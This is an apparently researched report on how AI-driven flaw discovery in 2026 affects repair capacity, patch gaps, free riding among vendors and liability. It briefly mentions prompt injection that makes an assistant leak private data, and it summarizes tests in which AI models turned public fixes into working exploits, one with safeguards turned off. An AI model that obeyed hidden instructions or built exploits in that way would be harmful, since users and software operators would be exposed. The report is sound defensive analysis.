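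Majumdar and Chavan wrote about attacks on AI systems, such as instructions hidden in a document that cause an AI assistant to reveal private data, but the mathematics of the race also applies to ordinary software if both sides are looking for the same flaw and the attacker can see how well the defender searches and repairs. The repair rate, μ, is harder to transfer because a company that runs an AI service can often repair it for all users at once, while repairing software that people install themselves depends on the maintainer and every operator. If one flaw works against 1,000 similar organizations, the attacker's gain, v, is 1,000 times as large, and so is the threshold.

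### Will the surge pass?

Some people expect the surge of reports to end once defenders have searched existing code. Lbath and colleagues cite a chart by Google's Heather Adkins and a report on the 2026 Linux maintainers' summit for this view. They also note that Anthropic expects defenders to gain the advantage over time. In March 2026, Tarreau suspected that people were reporting bugs faster than developers were writing them, and hoped this meant they were clearing a long backlog. rgmoore (2026) quotes the remark in *Significant raise of reports* and adds that developers would have to check new code just as thoroughly before accepting it.

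A reader of Stenberg's post was more definite, predicting in April that by the end of the year serious flaws would again turn up only occasionally. That looks wrong, since the monthly number of CVE records was still rising in October. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET, writing for WeLiveSecurity in August, gave no date but hoped for a peak followed by calm, with only better models finding new flaws. Anscombe acknowledged that this might be misplaced optimism.

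Stenberg and Gaynor are more doubtful. Stenberg does not think curl is close to zero bugs, and points out that fixes and new features both introduce more. Gaynor thinks teams that fix flaws one at a time will fall behind or have no time for anything else. Gaynor advises removing whole classes of flaws, even if individual fixes take somewhat longer in the meantime. By Gaynor's count, this is possible for six of the ten most common causes of the flaws that attackers were known to exploit in 2025.

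The two sides disagree less about old code than about what developers will add to it. A finite backlog of flaws can run out, but each better model is a reason to search the old code again, and each release adds new code to check. If the optimists are right, then by Stenberg's test most newly reported flaws should start to appear in code that is only months old.

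## From a reported flaw to an installed fix

A defender who finds a flaw before any attacker does has only a report at first. The flaw stays dangerous until a fix exists for every version still in use and is installed on every machine that needs it.

### The rule at each step

Suppose someone reports a flaw in an open-source library that reads image files. A maintainer first has to *triage* the report (check that the flaw is real and new, and decide how urgent it is), and then someone has to write a fix. Both steps follow the best-shot rule, since one competent person can do them for everyone who uses the library. Testing follows the total-effort rule, because each additional tester may notice something the fix breaks.

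After that, somebody may have to adapt the fix to each older version of the library that the maintainer still supports, which developers call *backporting*. Vendors who have built the library into their own products also have to release updates, and the people who run those products have to install them. An attacker who can choose among versions will choose one without the fix. Installation on a company network also comes close to the weakest-link rule. If 990 of 1,000 machines have the update, an intruder who gets in through one of the other ten may be able to reach the rest. Computers in different homes are more independent, so an owner who updates is mostly safe even if the neighbors don't.

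A fix has to get through every step, so the success rates multiply. If maintainers fix 70% of reported flaws, vendors pass on 80% of the fixes, and operators install 60% of the updates within a month, a typical machine is by then protected against only 34% of the reported flaws. Doubling the number of reports does not raise that share, and it lowers the share if maintainers can't keep up.

### How many reports lead to a fix

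Lbath and colleagues compared programs that report flaws in different ways. OSS-Fuzz is an automated testing service built into the workflow of the projects it tests. Big Sleep is a Google AI agent whose operators send selected reports to outside maintainers. The other three programs send reports in bulk. One is syzbot, which tests the Linux kernel automatically and predates AI-based discovery. The other two are Patch the Planet, which the security firm Trail of Bits runs, and Anthropic's program for open-source software.

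| Program | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% | Within 90 days of the report |
| Big Sleep | 87 | 82 | 94% | Up to October 2026 |
| syzbot | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% | Within 90 days of the report |
| Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 506 | 24% | Up to November 2026 |
| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% | Up to November 2026 |
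| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% | Up to November 2026 |

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that tracks its findings at each step. By November 2, 2026, its models had flagged 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and fixed 629, or 12%. They had replied to 3,635 reports, so at least two-thirds of the unfixed ones had received an answer. Anthropic and the firms had not yet reported some confirmed flaws because they lacked the capacity.

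The cumulative shares are lower than the shares that maintainers will eventually fix, because many of the reports are recent. If maintainers fixed every report exactly three months after it arrived, and the total number of reports doubled every month, only an eighth of the reports would be more than three months old on any given day. The fix rate would then appear to be 12.5%, even though maintainers fix everything. Anthropic's 12% could therefore mean that maintainers ignore most reports, or that they haven't got to them yet. The figures for OSS-Fuzz and syzbot avoid this problem by counting only fixes made within 90 days of each report.

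Even those two figures don't isolate the effect of how a report arrives. Lbath and colleagues point out that the programs differ in their targets and in how valid, severe and old their reports are. Projects that have integrated OSS-Fuzz have also shown that they want its reports. Duplicates can also distort the counts. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some of its totals fell between October and November because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates.

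False reports alone are unlikely to explain the difference between Anthropic's two groups. No outside firm had checked the reports Anthropic sent directly, but about 80% of them would have to be false to raise the share of real flaws fixed to 25%, and the firms rejected only 6% of the reports they reviewed. Other possible explanations are that the directly sent reports are newer or less severe, or that maintainers give priority to reports a person has checked, but the dashboard's totals don't show which is right.

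### Is repair now the limit?

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that the scarce resource is now the capacity to check, fix and ship. "Bugonomics" is their name for the economics of finding, proving and fixing flaws. They divide the cost of a search campaign into five parts:

total cost = generating candidates + validating them + showing their impact + preparing fixes + review and release.

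Cheaper models reduce the first part, but the rest still takes people's time unless AI can do that work too. In one campaign, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports about Firefox, of which Mozilla, Firefox's developer, accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. The public accounts of the campaign don't include costs or hours, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the model cost $10,000 to run and people's time cost $150 an hour. Checking each report took one hour, and fixing, reviewing and releasing each accepted flaw took another 20. The total would be $92,800, or about $4,200 per fix. Making the model ten times cheaper would save about 10%, while halving the 20 hours would save about 36%.

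Pesoli and colleagues recommend judging AI security tools by how many accepted fixes the tools produce per hour of a maintainer's time. They also want the companies that pay for the search to validate their findings and write candidate patches before contacting a maintainer. Patches alone don't remove the burden, though, because a security fix can change behavior that other software depends on. A maintainer can work through one such change by hand but would find it hard to understand a hundred at once.

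Sistany proposes that vendors calculate their *remediation coverage*, the number of flaws fixed divided by the number identified, each time they release a product. Only confirmed flaws count as identified, duplicates are removed, and a workaround does not count as a fix. A vendor could raise its score by searching less, so it would also have to state what it searched and how. No vendor publishes such a figure yet.

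Coverage of 60% may remove less than 60% of the risk, because teams tend to fix the quick flaws first. The slow ones often lie in a product's basic design or affect several components, and Sistany argues that these properties make a flaw valuable to an attacker. Suppose there are 100 known flaws, of which 80 are quick to fix and have a 1% chance each of being used in an attack, while 20 are slow to fix and have a 5% chance each. A team that fixes 60 of the quick ones has 60% coverage but prevents only a third of the expected attacks. If a better tool lets it fix all 80, coverage rises to 80%, but the team still prevents only 44% of the expected attacks.

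Sistany offers no data on how strong this pattern is, and acknowledges an important exception, which is that memory errors in code that reads files from strangers usually take little work to fix and are very valuable to attackers. It is easier to accept Sistany's point that a company's list of confirmed, ranked and unfixed flaws saves an attacker the work of finding them, yet often sits in an ordinary issue tracker with no special protection.

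The main counterargument is that AI is also getting better at repair. Sistany cites research systems that produce plausible patches for more than 80% of the flaws in benchmarks of C and C++ code. "Plausible" means that the patch stops the known attack and passes the existing tests, a lower standard than correctness. The benchmarks also leave out some of the hardest work because they use flaws that somebody has already located and can reproduce. Sistany thinks most of the effort goes into working out what else a change affects, backporting it, scheduling the release and getting customers to upgrade. This argument would fail if writing the patch took most of the effort, and Sistany knows of no published breakdown that would settle the question.

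AI agents have already taken on one item from that list. Lbath and colleagues report that Linux maintainers merged every backport submitted by an agent called PortGPT. Maintainers also accepted 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet. Cheaper models can write fixes too. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80% of the flaws in one benchmark, while two closed OpenAI models fixed 81% to 84%.

A company that owns the code can also expand its repair capacity quickly. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, according to Pesoli and colleagues. Its engineers had connected the AI search to their existing systems for removing duplicates, tracking bugs, checking patches and preparing releases. An outside finder can write a good patch but can't release it, and many open-source maintainers have little time to review one. The evidence that repair capacity is limited is therefore much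 stronger when outside finders send reports in bulk to maintainers than when vendors search their own products.

### What a public fix gives away

A fix changes the faulty code, so anyone who compares the code before and after can see roughly where the flaw was. In an open-source project, the change is often public before the release that contains it. For closed software such as Windows, attackers can compare the program files before and after an update. They can then attack machines during the *patch gap*, the time between a fix becoming public and being installed.

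Vendors try to make the comparison harder. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who are slow to update (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). It also describes security fixes in its public code as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's German news report *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). These measures helped when few people could work backward from a fix to an attack. The WannaCry worm struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the fix. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit.

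Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, recall those cases and test how much of this work Anthropic's models can now do alone. An "N-day" is a publicly known flaw that some machines still have. They gave the models the fixes for 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages, along with versions of the engine from before and after each fix. Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the flaws, 13 of them within 40 minutes each. It turned eight into working exploits in about 12 hours. The first took just under an hour, from a fix that users would not receive for another 18 days. Opus 4.8, the best of Anthropic's public models in the test, produced two exploits with its safeguards turned off.

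Xiao and colleagues then tested Mythos Preview on 21 flaws in the core of Windows, without source code. The model triggered 18 of them, and in eight cases it went from an ordinary account to full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and the model triggered 13 of those. Even Windows Autopatch, a comparatively fast update service, takes about a week to offer an update to 90% of a company's machines and forces a restart only on day 11.

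These tests cover only part of an attack. A criminal also has to choose targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. In the Firefox test, the models attacked the engine on its own, without the rest of the browser and its protections.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, ran a more demanding test for the research group Epoch AI, using the open-weight model GLM-5.3 against the whole Firefox browser. According to KIberblick, the researchers gave the model a Firefox release, some simple tools and everything public on the day of that release, and told it to look for fixes that users did not yet have. The model worked out which changes concerned security and chose the flaws itself. It built a web page that could steal a file from anyone who opened it, and succeeded against all six Firefox releases current between September 17 and October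 26, 2026. Epoch AI puts the cost at about $1,000 per release.

The six successes are not fully independent, however. *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian news report, says that each attack took 12 to 48 hours to develop and also relied on the same unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered every time. Public fixes therefore supplied only part of each attack. Mozilla closed the unpublished flaw in Firefox 159 after the researchers reported it, so the results don't show whether GLM-5.3 could attack later versions the same way. The researchers spent about $100,000 on similar attempts against Chrome without success.

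An attacker may not need to see a fix to find the flaw. Pesoli and colleagues note that a flaw is easier to find once the searcher knows its type or which component contains it. An attacker with a cheap and capable model could need only a rumor that a certain library has a serious problem. Keeping the fix secret until release would then give less protection than it used to. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy has proposed several responses for open-source projects. They include developing software in private, releasing updates continuously, and "virtual patching", in which a network service blocks attacks on a flaw before the software is fixed.

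In Rescorla's calculation, more frequent rediscovery strengthens the case for reporting flaws, but faster exploitation weakens it because the public attacks that follow a fix start sooner and do more harm. A vendor that fixes more flaws therefore also needs to get its fixes to users faster.

### Getting the fix installed

Sistany cites figures from Verizon's 2026 data breach report, which draws on more than a billion records of detected flaws. The figures cover the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Organizations fully fixed 26% of these in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix one fully rose from 32 days to 43, and the share left entirely untouched rose from 12% to 16%.

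The organizations had more flaws to fix. Qualys, a security company that worked on the report, counted 527 million instances of these flaws on its customers' systems, up 78% from 296 million. If Verizon's percentages apply to those instances, organizations closed about 137 million in 2025, up 22% from about 112 million the year before. Qualys's median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days, but that figure covers only the flaws that people closed.

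Most of this work is installing fixes that already exist, so a better tool for writing patches would not help much. This supports Sistany's view that writing the patch is often not what holds defenders back. It is weak evidence about how many flaws vendors leave in their own products, which remediation coverage at release would measure.

Automatic updates move installation from weakest link toward best shot. A network is only as safe as its slowest machines when each operator decides separately whether to update, but when the vendor installs the update for everyone, one competent party does the work for all. Lbath and colleagues cite research on 8.4 million vulnerable machines in which silent updates reached half the machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual ones. Many machines still need a restart to finish updating, and industrial equipment and medical devices may have to wait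 for scheduled maintenance.

At that speed, even silent updates are too slow for an attacker who has an exploit within a day. If half the remaining machines receive the fix every 27 days, 97% are still vulnerable after one day and 46% after 30 days. An attacker who used to need a month to develop an exploit and now needs a day can reach about twice as many vulnerable machines. To cut that share to 46% within a day, the vendor would have to update half the remaining machines every 22 hours. Mozilla has moved its small updates between major versions from monthly to roughly weekly. Public records do not yet show that real attacks come sooner after disclosure, so defenders may still have some time to make such changes.

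### When a fix causes the damage

Updating faster leaves less time for testing, and a faulty fix can stop a system from working just as an attack can. A fix may also be incomplete. Lbath and colleagues cite a study from before AI-written patches in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not completely remove the flaw.

There are few figures on how often hurried fixes break things. In a study of automated security updates to the components that projects depend on, projects accepted 65% of the updates, and 3% broke the build, meaning the software no longer compiled or passed its checks. If the Defense Factory's rollback rate of 0.53% applied to the 423 bugs Mozilla fixed in April, about two of those fixes would have been rolled back. These figures don't measure how much an outage harms the people who depend on the software.

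Whether to test an update before installing it depends on the risk of an outage and the risk of a break-in. Suppose an outage would cost a hospital $100,000 and a break-in would cost it $1 million. If an untested update has a 0.5% chance of causing an outage, installing it immediately has an expected cost of $500. Testing it for a week first might avoid that cost, but is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in during the week is below 0.05%. When attackers took a month to build an exploit, the first week was fairly safe. If they can build one in an afternoon, the hospital may do better to install the update at once and prepare to reverse it.

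Vendors face the same choice on a larger scale. Releasing an update to 1% of users first limits the damage from a mistake, but it also shows attackers the fix while the other 99% remain exposed. Combining many fixes in one release saves testing, but one faulty fix can then make users put off all of them. According to the Russian account of Epoch AI's study, attackers may also be able to combine several flaws fixed at the same time into a single attack. If automatic updates cause outages, customers may turn them off, which would again leave each network as exposed as the machine that is slowest to update.

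## Free riding among small vendors and open-source maintainers

Small vendors have two reasons not to pay for the work behind these updates. If they all build on the same open-source component, each can leave its upkeep to the others. If their systems are connected, each may decide that protecting itself is pointless because an intruder will get in through another vendor's system anyway. AI tools can ease both problems, but cheap scanning alone doesn't solve either.

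### A component that everyone uses

OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that for two years had let strangers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. OpenSSL then had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, plus some consulting income, although many of the world's richest companies relied on it. It received serious funding only after Heartbleed. Stenberg, who leads curl, admits in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) to being "jealous of those projects that shipped a horrible bug", because some of them could then hire full-time engineers.

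More money did not remove all the old flaws. Holterhoff (2026) reports in *AI Slop & the Vulnerability Treadmill* that an AI system from the security company Aisle found all twelve flaws that OpenSSL announced in January 2026. Some had been in the code for at least 25 years.

Free riding explains why a component like this can go unfunded for so long. Suppose 100 vendors build on one library, and an audit of its code costs 50 and is worth 2 to each of them. The audit is worth 200 in total, but a vendor that paid for it alone would lose 48, so nobody pays. No vendor here has enough at stake to do the work by itself, unlike the large vendor in the earlier two-vendor model.

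If AI cut the cost of the audit to 1.5, any one of the 100 vendors would gain by paying for all of it, even if the other 99 contributed nothing.

### When one payer would be enough

The audit may still not happen. Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) analyzed groups in which everyone gets something they want if one member does the work. Each member would do it if nobody else were going to, but would prefer that someone else did. Diekmann linked this to the "diffusion of responsibility" that psychologists had described in 1968, in which people who could help each leave it to the others.

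The biologist Archetti (2009), in *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group*, works out the odds for animals that have seen a predator and would each prefer that another one gave the alarm. The same calculation applies to the vendors. Suppose they are all alike and have no way to agree on who should pay, so each holds back with the same probability g. A vendor that pays for the audit keeps 2 − c, where c is the cost. A vendor that holds back gets 2 for free unless the other 99 hold back too, which happens with probability g⁹⁹. In equilibrium the two choices must be equally good, so

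2 − c = 2 × (1 − g⁹⁹), which gives g⁹⁹ = c/2.

The chance that nobody pays is g¹⁰⁰, or (c/2)^(100/99).

| Cost of the audit | Chance that a particular vendor pays | Chance that nobody pays | Chance that two or more pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.3% | 75% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 2.3% | 10% | 67% |
| 0.02 | 4.5% | 1% | 95% |

An audit that costs 1.5 is worth more than that to any one vendor, yet three times out of four it doesn't happen. Having more vendors makes this worse. With only two, the chance that nobody pays would be 56% at a cost of 1.5 and 1% at a cost of 0.2.

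As the audit gets cheaper, the problem shifts from no vendor auditing the code to several vendors duplicating the work. At a cost of 0.02, between four and five vendors on average audit the same code, and all of them report to the maintainer. The Linux kernel's security list, which receives duplicate reports daily, looks more like the bottom row of the table than the top one.

The 75% is probably too pessimistic. In laboratory versions of the game, people volunteer more often than this equilibrium predicts, and real vendors usually differ. Archetti points out that if one member can act more cheaply than the others, it will be the first to act. The vendors could also take turns, each paying for one audit in a hundred. But they would have to know about one another, and most users of curl's library never tell even the project that they use it, as Stenberg notes in *30 years of Internet transfers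 with curl*.

### Who pays to check and fix

An audit protects nobody until someone has checked the findings and fixed the real flaws. Suppose the scan costs 0.2, and checking, fixing and releasing cost another 40. The total of 40.2 is far below the 200 that the vendors would gain together, but about 20 times what any one of them would gain. Once again, no vendor has a financial reason to pay for the work alone, even if the scan were free.

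Vendors also have less reason to scan when maintainers leave reported bugs unfixed. If maintainers fix only a quarter of the bugs reported to them, roughly the share in some of the bulk reporting programs described earlier, a scan is worth 0.5 to each vendor instead of 2. If a scan costs 0.2, the chance that nobody scans then rises from 10% to 40%.

Many people who search for flaws can benefit even if the software doesn't become safer. They may want a bounty, a CVE record with their name on it or publicity for a security product. Holterhoff argues that current incentives reward finding flaws over fixing them, and estimates that a plausible report costs pennies to generate but takes an expert an hour to evaluate.

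Small companies face this too. Holterhoff interviewed a co-founder of Screenly, a software company that received 331 reports in less than six months and confirmed 39 of them as vulnerabilities. Many of the rest were duplicates. The company had to build its own tool to sort the reports. It also had to spread the reviewing over several teams, which an unpaid maintainer can't do. It considered closing the program but decided the reports were still worth having as a kind of free security test.

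The Node.js project began requiring a minimum reputation score from people who submit reports, which keeps out junk but can also keep out a newcomer who has found a real flaw. Offering a bounty can make an under-maintained project less secure, according to research by Ryan Ellis of Northeastern University that Holterhoff cites, because it attracts attention and costs that the project can't absorb.

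Paying maintainers seems to help more. Tidelift, a company that pays them to follow secure development practices, found in a 2024 survey that paid maintainers were 55% more likely than unpaid ones to do critical security and maintenance work. The figure may overstate the effect of pay, since Tidelift sells this service and well-run projects may attract pay more easily.

### How curl's problem changed

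curl shows what happens when finding flaws gets cheap and handling them doesn't. Stenberg estimates that it runs in thirty billion installations. Its security team consists of seven experienced maintainers, by Stenberg's account, and several of them usually work on each report, for anything from hours to days.

The project began paying a bounty for valid reports in 2019. According to Holterhoff, it paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, or a little more than $1,000 each. The program received almost 600 reports in just over six years, about two a week. During 2025, more and more people sent in AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist, and the maintainers had to refute them one by one. They ended the bounty on February 1, 2026. In a conference talk that winter, Stenberg complained about the junk but acknowledged that AI tools sometimes found flaws that other tools had missed (Brockmeier,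 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

Reports to curl kept coming without the bounty, and they got much better from March, as Stenberg describes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). By late May curl was receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024, so people evidently no longer needed a bounty to search it for flaws.

Reports of real flaws took the maintainers more work than false ones. They can close a false report once they have refuted it, but for a real flaw they also have to judge how serious it is, write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code, write a public advisory and keep in touch with the finder. If each report takes six hours of work in total, one a day adds up to 42 hours a week, or a full-time job. Stenberg, who already worked about 50 hours a week on curl, had to work more. He appealed to companies that use curl to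 buy support contracts so that the project could pay more developers, but did not expect much to change.

Outside help could add to the maintainers' workload. In June 2026, an engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl. Stenberg reported in his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, on June 12 that the review had given the maintainers 22 more issues to deal with, one of which they were then treating as a confirmed vulnerability.

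The maintainers then announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that they would take a break from accepting vulnerability reports in July. Customers with paid support contracts were exempt, according to the news item *Stenberg* (2026), so companies that paid got a benefit that free riders couldn't get. Stenberg later wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

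The maintainers had expected a flood of reports when they reopened, but only seven arrived in the first week, one of which they confirmed as a minor flaw, according to *Daniel's week* of August 8, 2026. That is close to the rate in May, so reporters had apparently not saved up a month's worth of findings. They may have searched less during the closure or found flaws without reporting them, and the maintainers would not be able to tell which.

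The relief was brief. Since October 26 the project has asked people to report minor flaws in public, because its key maintainers were close to their limit. Anyone can now help to assess and fix these flaws, but attackers can also read about them sooner. By November the maintainers had confirmed 81 flaws in 2026, compared with the 188 they had published in the project's entire history up to early May.

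curl may have had a harder year than most projects. Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in 2026 in the time between a report and its fix, although the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled. Maintainers as a group therefore seem to have kept up so far. If many of them did it as Stenberg did, by working longer hours, they can't keep up with another doubling in the same way.

### Do free scanners solve it?

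If a scan costs nothing, someone will surely run it, and maintainers who can scan their own code don't have to wait for vendors to pay for scans. Anthropic's OSS Scanner comes close to this by repeatedly checking important open-source projects for free. curl joined at the end of October 2026.

On November 5 the scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as no bug at all. The last claim had the issue backwards, and its suggested change would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Some proposed patches were almost exactly right, but most fixes took human work. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote. He thought the project might reconsider taking part if the findings remained this trivial.

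But in September the same scanner had already found one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. A malicious server could in principle exploit the flaw to run its own code on a user's machine, though Stenberg considers a successful attack unlikely. The maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. They can't know in advance which reports will be this important.

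So free scanners largely end free riding on the search. In the vendor example, checking and repair still cost 40, and may cost more because the scanners produce more findings to check. Anthropic's contributions in spring 2026 were similarly uneven. Holterhoff reports that the company committed $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations. Maintainers can use the credits to write patches as well as to search, but not to cover their living expenses.

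The answer would be different if whoever runs the scanner also did most of the repair. Aisle comes close, since its engineers found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities and also contributed several dozen code changes. Stenberg calls the experience entirely positive. If tools could check their own findings, rank their severity accurately and write patches that a maintainer can approve quickly, the 40 might fall below 2. A single vendor would then have reason to pay for all of it, although the volunteer's dilemma would apply to that payment too.

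### Vendors that can infect one another

Vendors can depend on each other without sharing a component. Two small vendors may have access to each other's systems, for example because one runs the other's customer support. *Interdependent Security* (2002), by the economists Kunreuther and Heal, studies parties in this position. Its main example is airlines, which can screen the bags they check in themselves but have no time to screen those arriving on connecting flights.

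Let p be the chance that an unprotected vendor suffers a direct attack, and q the chance that an unprotected vendor passes an attack on to its partner. An attack costs the victim L, and a second one does no further damage. Protection costs c. It stops direct attacks and keeps the vendor from infecting its partner, but it doesn't stop attacks from the partner. If p = 0.1, q = 0.2 and L = 1,000, a vendor's expected costs are as follows.

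| | Partner is protected | Partner is unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor protects itself | c | c + 200 |
| Vendor does not | 100 | 280 |

Direct attacks account for 100 of the 280, and attacks passed on by the partner account for the other 180. The partner's 20% chance of passing on an attack counts only in the 90% of cases in which the vendor has not already suffered one.

With a protected partner, protection is worth buying if c is below 100. With an unprotected partner, c + 200 must be below 280, so c must be below 80. In general, the two limits are p × L and p × L × (1 − q). The second is lower because protection is wasted whenever the attack would have come through the partner anyway.

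At a cost of 90, the vendors could therefore end up in either of two equilibria. If both protect themselves, each pays 90. If neither does, each expects to lose 280, but a vendor that protected itself alone would face costs of 290. Each would protect itself if it could count on the other to do the same, whereas the vendors in the audit example wanted to leave the work to each other.

Suppose AI cuts the cost of protection from 90 to 30. Each vendor now protects itself whatever the other does, and mutual neglect disappears.

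It can come back if AI also helps attackers. An AI agent that has broken into one vendor might quickly find the passwords and connections that lead to its partner. If q rises to 0.8, the lower limit drops to 100 × 0.2, or 20, which is below the protection cost of 30. If both vendors neglect protection, each expects to lose 820, while a vendor that protected itself alone would face expected costs of 830. Mutual protection at 30 each is still an equilibrium, so vendors that already protect themselves won't necessarily stop, but unprotected vendors are no longer certain to start.

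More frequent direct attacks have the opposite effect. If p also doubles to 0.2, the lower limit rises to 40, and protection that costs 30 is worth buying whatever the partner does. A vendor therefore has more reason to protect itself when AI makes it easier to break in from outside, and less reason when AI makes it easier for attacks to spread between partners.

Vendors can go back to neglecting protection if the group grows, even when the attacks don't change. With ten connected vendors and q at its original 0.2, a vendor with nine unprotected partners escapes infection from all of them with probability 0.8⁹, or about 13%. Protection saves it 100 only in those cases, so protection is worth at most 13.4, which is again less than its cost of 30. In Kunreuther and Heal's formula, this maximum value keeps falling toward zero as the group grows. Airlines have less of this problem because a suitcase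 bomb can destroy only one plane, whereas malicious code can copy itself to every partner.

For computer networks, Kunreuther and Heal assume that q is no higher than p, since a machine has to catch a virus before it can spread it. The numbers here instead pair a p of 0.1 with a q of 0.2 or 0.8, which fits attackers who use a vendor mainly as a way into other companies and do the vendor itself little harm. If q can't exceed 0.1, mutual neglect still returns at a cost of 30, but only once there are 13 vendors, compared with seven when q is 0.2.

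### Tipping a group into protecting itself

A group stuck in mutual neglect doesn't need to persuade every member to protect itself, because each vendor that does removes one source of infection and makes protection more valuable to the rest. The table shows the most that one of the ten vendors would pay for protection when q is 0.2.

| Other vendors already protected | Other vendors unprotected | Most that a vendor would pay for protection |
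|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 13.4 |
| 3 | 6 | 26.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 32.8 |
| 6 | 3 | 51.2 |
| 9 | 0 | 100 |

When protection costs 30, no other vendor buys it if only three are protected, but four are enough to start a chain of purchases. Each of the other six then has only five unprotected partners and would pay up to 32.8 for protection. When one of them buys it, the remaining five have an even stronger reason to follow. Economists call this *tipping*. In this example, each vendor expects to lose about 879 if none of them buys protection and pays 30 if they all do.

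Kunreuther and Heal treat all parties as identical. Their follow-up, *You Only Die Once* (2003), gives conditions for tipping when parties differ, a more realistic assumption for vendors. Suppose AI cuts the cost of protection to 10 for four of the ten vendors, perhaps because they have newer systems, and to 30 for the other six. The four protect themselves whatever the others do, because 10 is below 13.4, and the six then follow. An uneven spread of AI tools is therefore less harmful here than under the strict weakest-link rule, where the six would have held everyone back.

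More contagious attacks make tipping harder. If q is 0.4 instead of 0.2, seven vendors must be protected before the last three will join them. Vendors can lower q by giving partners less access to their systems, which makes protection more worthwhile for everyone. In a real group, nobody knows p or q precisely, so a vendor may be unable to tell whether its partners are one or five members short of the tipping point.

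### Protecting the network or preparing for its failure

A vendor that can't rely on others can instead limit the damage an attack does to it, for example by keeping backups. Grossklags and colleagues call this self-insurance and contrast it with protection. Unlike protection, self-insurance helps only the party that buys it.

In the shared-audit example, suppose each vendor could spend 1 on private measures that make flaws in the library harmless to it. If the audit costs 50, every vendor does this, and together they spend 100 to avoid losses that a single audit would have prevented for half the price. If AI cuts the cost of the audit to 1.5, each vendor still prefers its private measures to paying for the audit alone. With private measures available, a vendor would pay for the audit alone only if it cost less than 1, instead of less than 2. Grossklags and colleagues find that, of the three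 standard rules, best shot is the one under which a group gains most from having somebody who can direct it, because one party's work can protect all the others.

Under the weakest-link rule, the choice between protection and backups depends on how careful the least careful vendor is. Suppose an attack costs each unprotected vendor 100 on average, full protection costs 30, and complete backups cost 60. If the least careful vendor buys half of full protection, the others gain nothing from buying more. Each then pays 15 for protection and expects to lose another 50, or 65 in total, so they all switch to backups at 60. They would stay with protection only if everyone bought at least 57% of the full level.

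If AI cuts the cost of full protection to 3, that minimum falls to 41%, and a vendor that does half the work no longer leads the others to give up on protection. But if AI also cuts the cost of backups to 20, the minimum rises to 82%. A cheap way to recover from attacks can therefore make a group unwilling to prevent them. This may be fine for the vendors, who can restore their files, but their customers are worse off because backups don't undo data theft.

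The weakest-target game fits a criminal looking for an easy victim among many small vendors. Each vendor wants to be slightly better protected than the worst one. No fixed set of choices is stable, so they choose at random. With the original costs, each vendor in a group of two buys backups 40% of the time. In a group of 100, each buys them only 0.5% of the time, because each expects someone else to be the easiest target. In the version where the attacker always succeeds, the group would do better to agree on a victim, insure it fully and have everyone else protect themselves just enough to be safer than the victim. A *honeypot*, a decoy computer with nothing valuable on it, can serve as the victim instead of a real vendor.

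## What liability, standards and pooled funding change

Vendors that leave security work to one another rarely agree on a better arrangement on their own. Courts, regulators and funders can change what each vendor gains or pays, but a remedy that works under the total-effort rule can fail completely under the weakest-link rule.

### Liability when efforts add up

Varian looks for a fine that would lead self-interested parties to the social optimum. Under total effort, the party with the lowest cost per unit of effort should pay a fine equal to everyone else's losses if the system fails. That party then stands to lose as much as the whole group, so it chooses the effort that is best for the group.

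The large vendor gains 10 if the system works, and the small one gains 4. If a unit of effort costs the large vendor 1 and the small one 0.5, the large vendor still does all the work without liability, and reliability is 0.90. If the small vendor must pay 10 whenever the system fails, it has 14 at stake and increases its effort x until 14 × e^(−x) = 0.5, which is 3.33 units. Reliability rises to 0.96, and the vendors' combined net gain rises from 10.30 to 11.83. Making the large vendor pay 4 for a failure instead would raise the combined gain only to 10.36, because the vendor whose effort costs more would still do the work.

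The fine can go to the large vendor as compensation. Full compensation removes that vendor's reason to make an effort, but in this case the optimum requires none from it. Varian warns that in practice a party may want to suffer harm if the compensation is too generous, and that each failure would attract many plaintiffs seeking all they can get.

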